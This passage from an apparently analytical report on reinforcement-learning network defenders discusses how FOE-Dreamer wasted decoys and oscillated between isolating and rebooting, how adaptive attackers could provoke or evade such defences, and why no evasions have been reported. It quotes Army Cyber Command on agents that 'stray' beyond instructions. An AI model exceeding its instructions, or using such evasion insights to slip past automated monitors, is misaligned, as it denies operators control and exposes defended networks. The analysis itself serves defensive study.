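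FOE-Dreamer also learns to predict the attacker's next action and target. During training, the testbed supplies the correct answers, which the policy never receives. On a real network, nobody would have those answers for an intrusion that went unnoticed, so a defender that kept learning this way would get no correction from the attacks that evaded it.

The trained defender lost an average of 48 points to a cautious attacker and 38 to a bolder one, compared with 138 and 88 for hand-written rules. But against the bolder attacker, it sometimes used both of its decoys in the first 30 of 100 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to a second machine. Against the cautious one, it sometimes switched back and forth between isolating and rebooting when it could not tell which attacker it faced, which disrupted users for no benefit. Du and Kiekintveld have not counted how often these failures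 occur. Both occurred against fixed scripts that were not designed to cause them, and an adaptive attacker could provoke them on purpose.

### No reported incidents, and why that means little

The sources reviewed here are research papers, trade journalism, and announcements by companies and governments. None reports that an attacker has evaded or misled a deployed RL defence. We did not check incident databases, wider news coverage or security vendors' records, so a case may already be public.

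Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence of safety, because so few of these defenders appear to be in service. Suppose there were ten, each with a 10 percent chance of being gamed in a given year, and one case in ten became public. The chance of a year without a public case would be

(1 − 0.1 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent

Organisations also have reason to keep such failures secret, since other attackers could learn what works from a published account. Miles and colleagues call it "exceptional" for their programme to publish a summary of its defence research.

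Successful evasion may go unreported because there may be no alert for staff to investigate. If they discover the breach later, they would need a record of what the policy observed and did at the time to work out whether the attacker shaped the traffic to fool the policy or the policy just missed it. Misdirection leaves more traces, but staff could easily blame an unnecessary quarantine on an ordinary false alarm.

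Lawrence quotes the head of Army Cyber Command as saying that none of its agents "have strayed to this point". The remark concerns agents that exceed their instructions, so it does not cover an agent that follows its instructions but overlooks an intruder.

The lack of reported cases could also mean that attackers have easier ways in, as elShehaby and Matrawy's argument about the practicality of evasion would suggest. For example, an intruder with a stolen password may not need to fool the policy.
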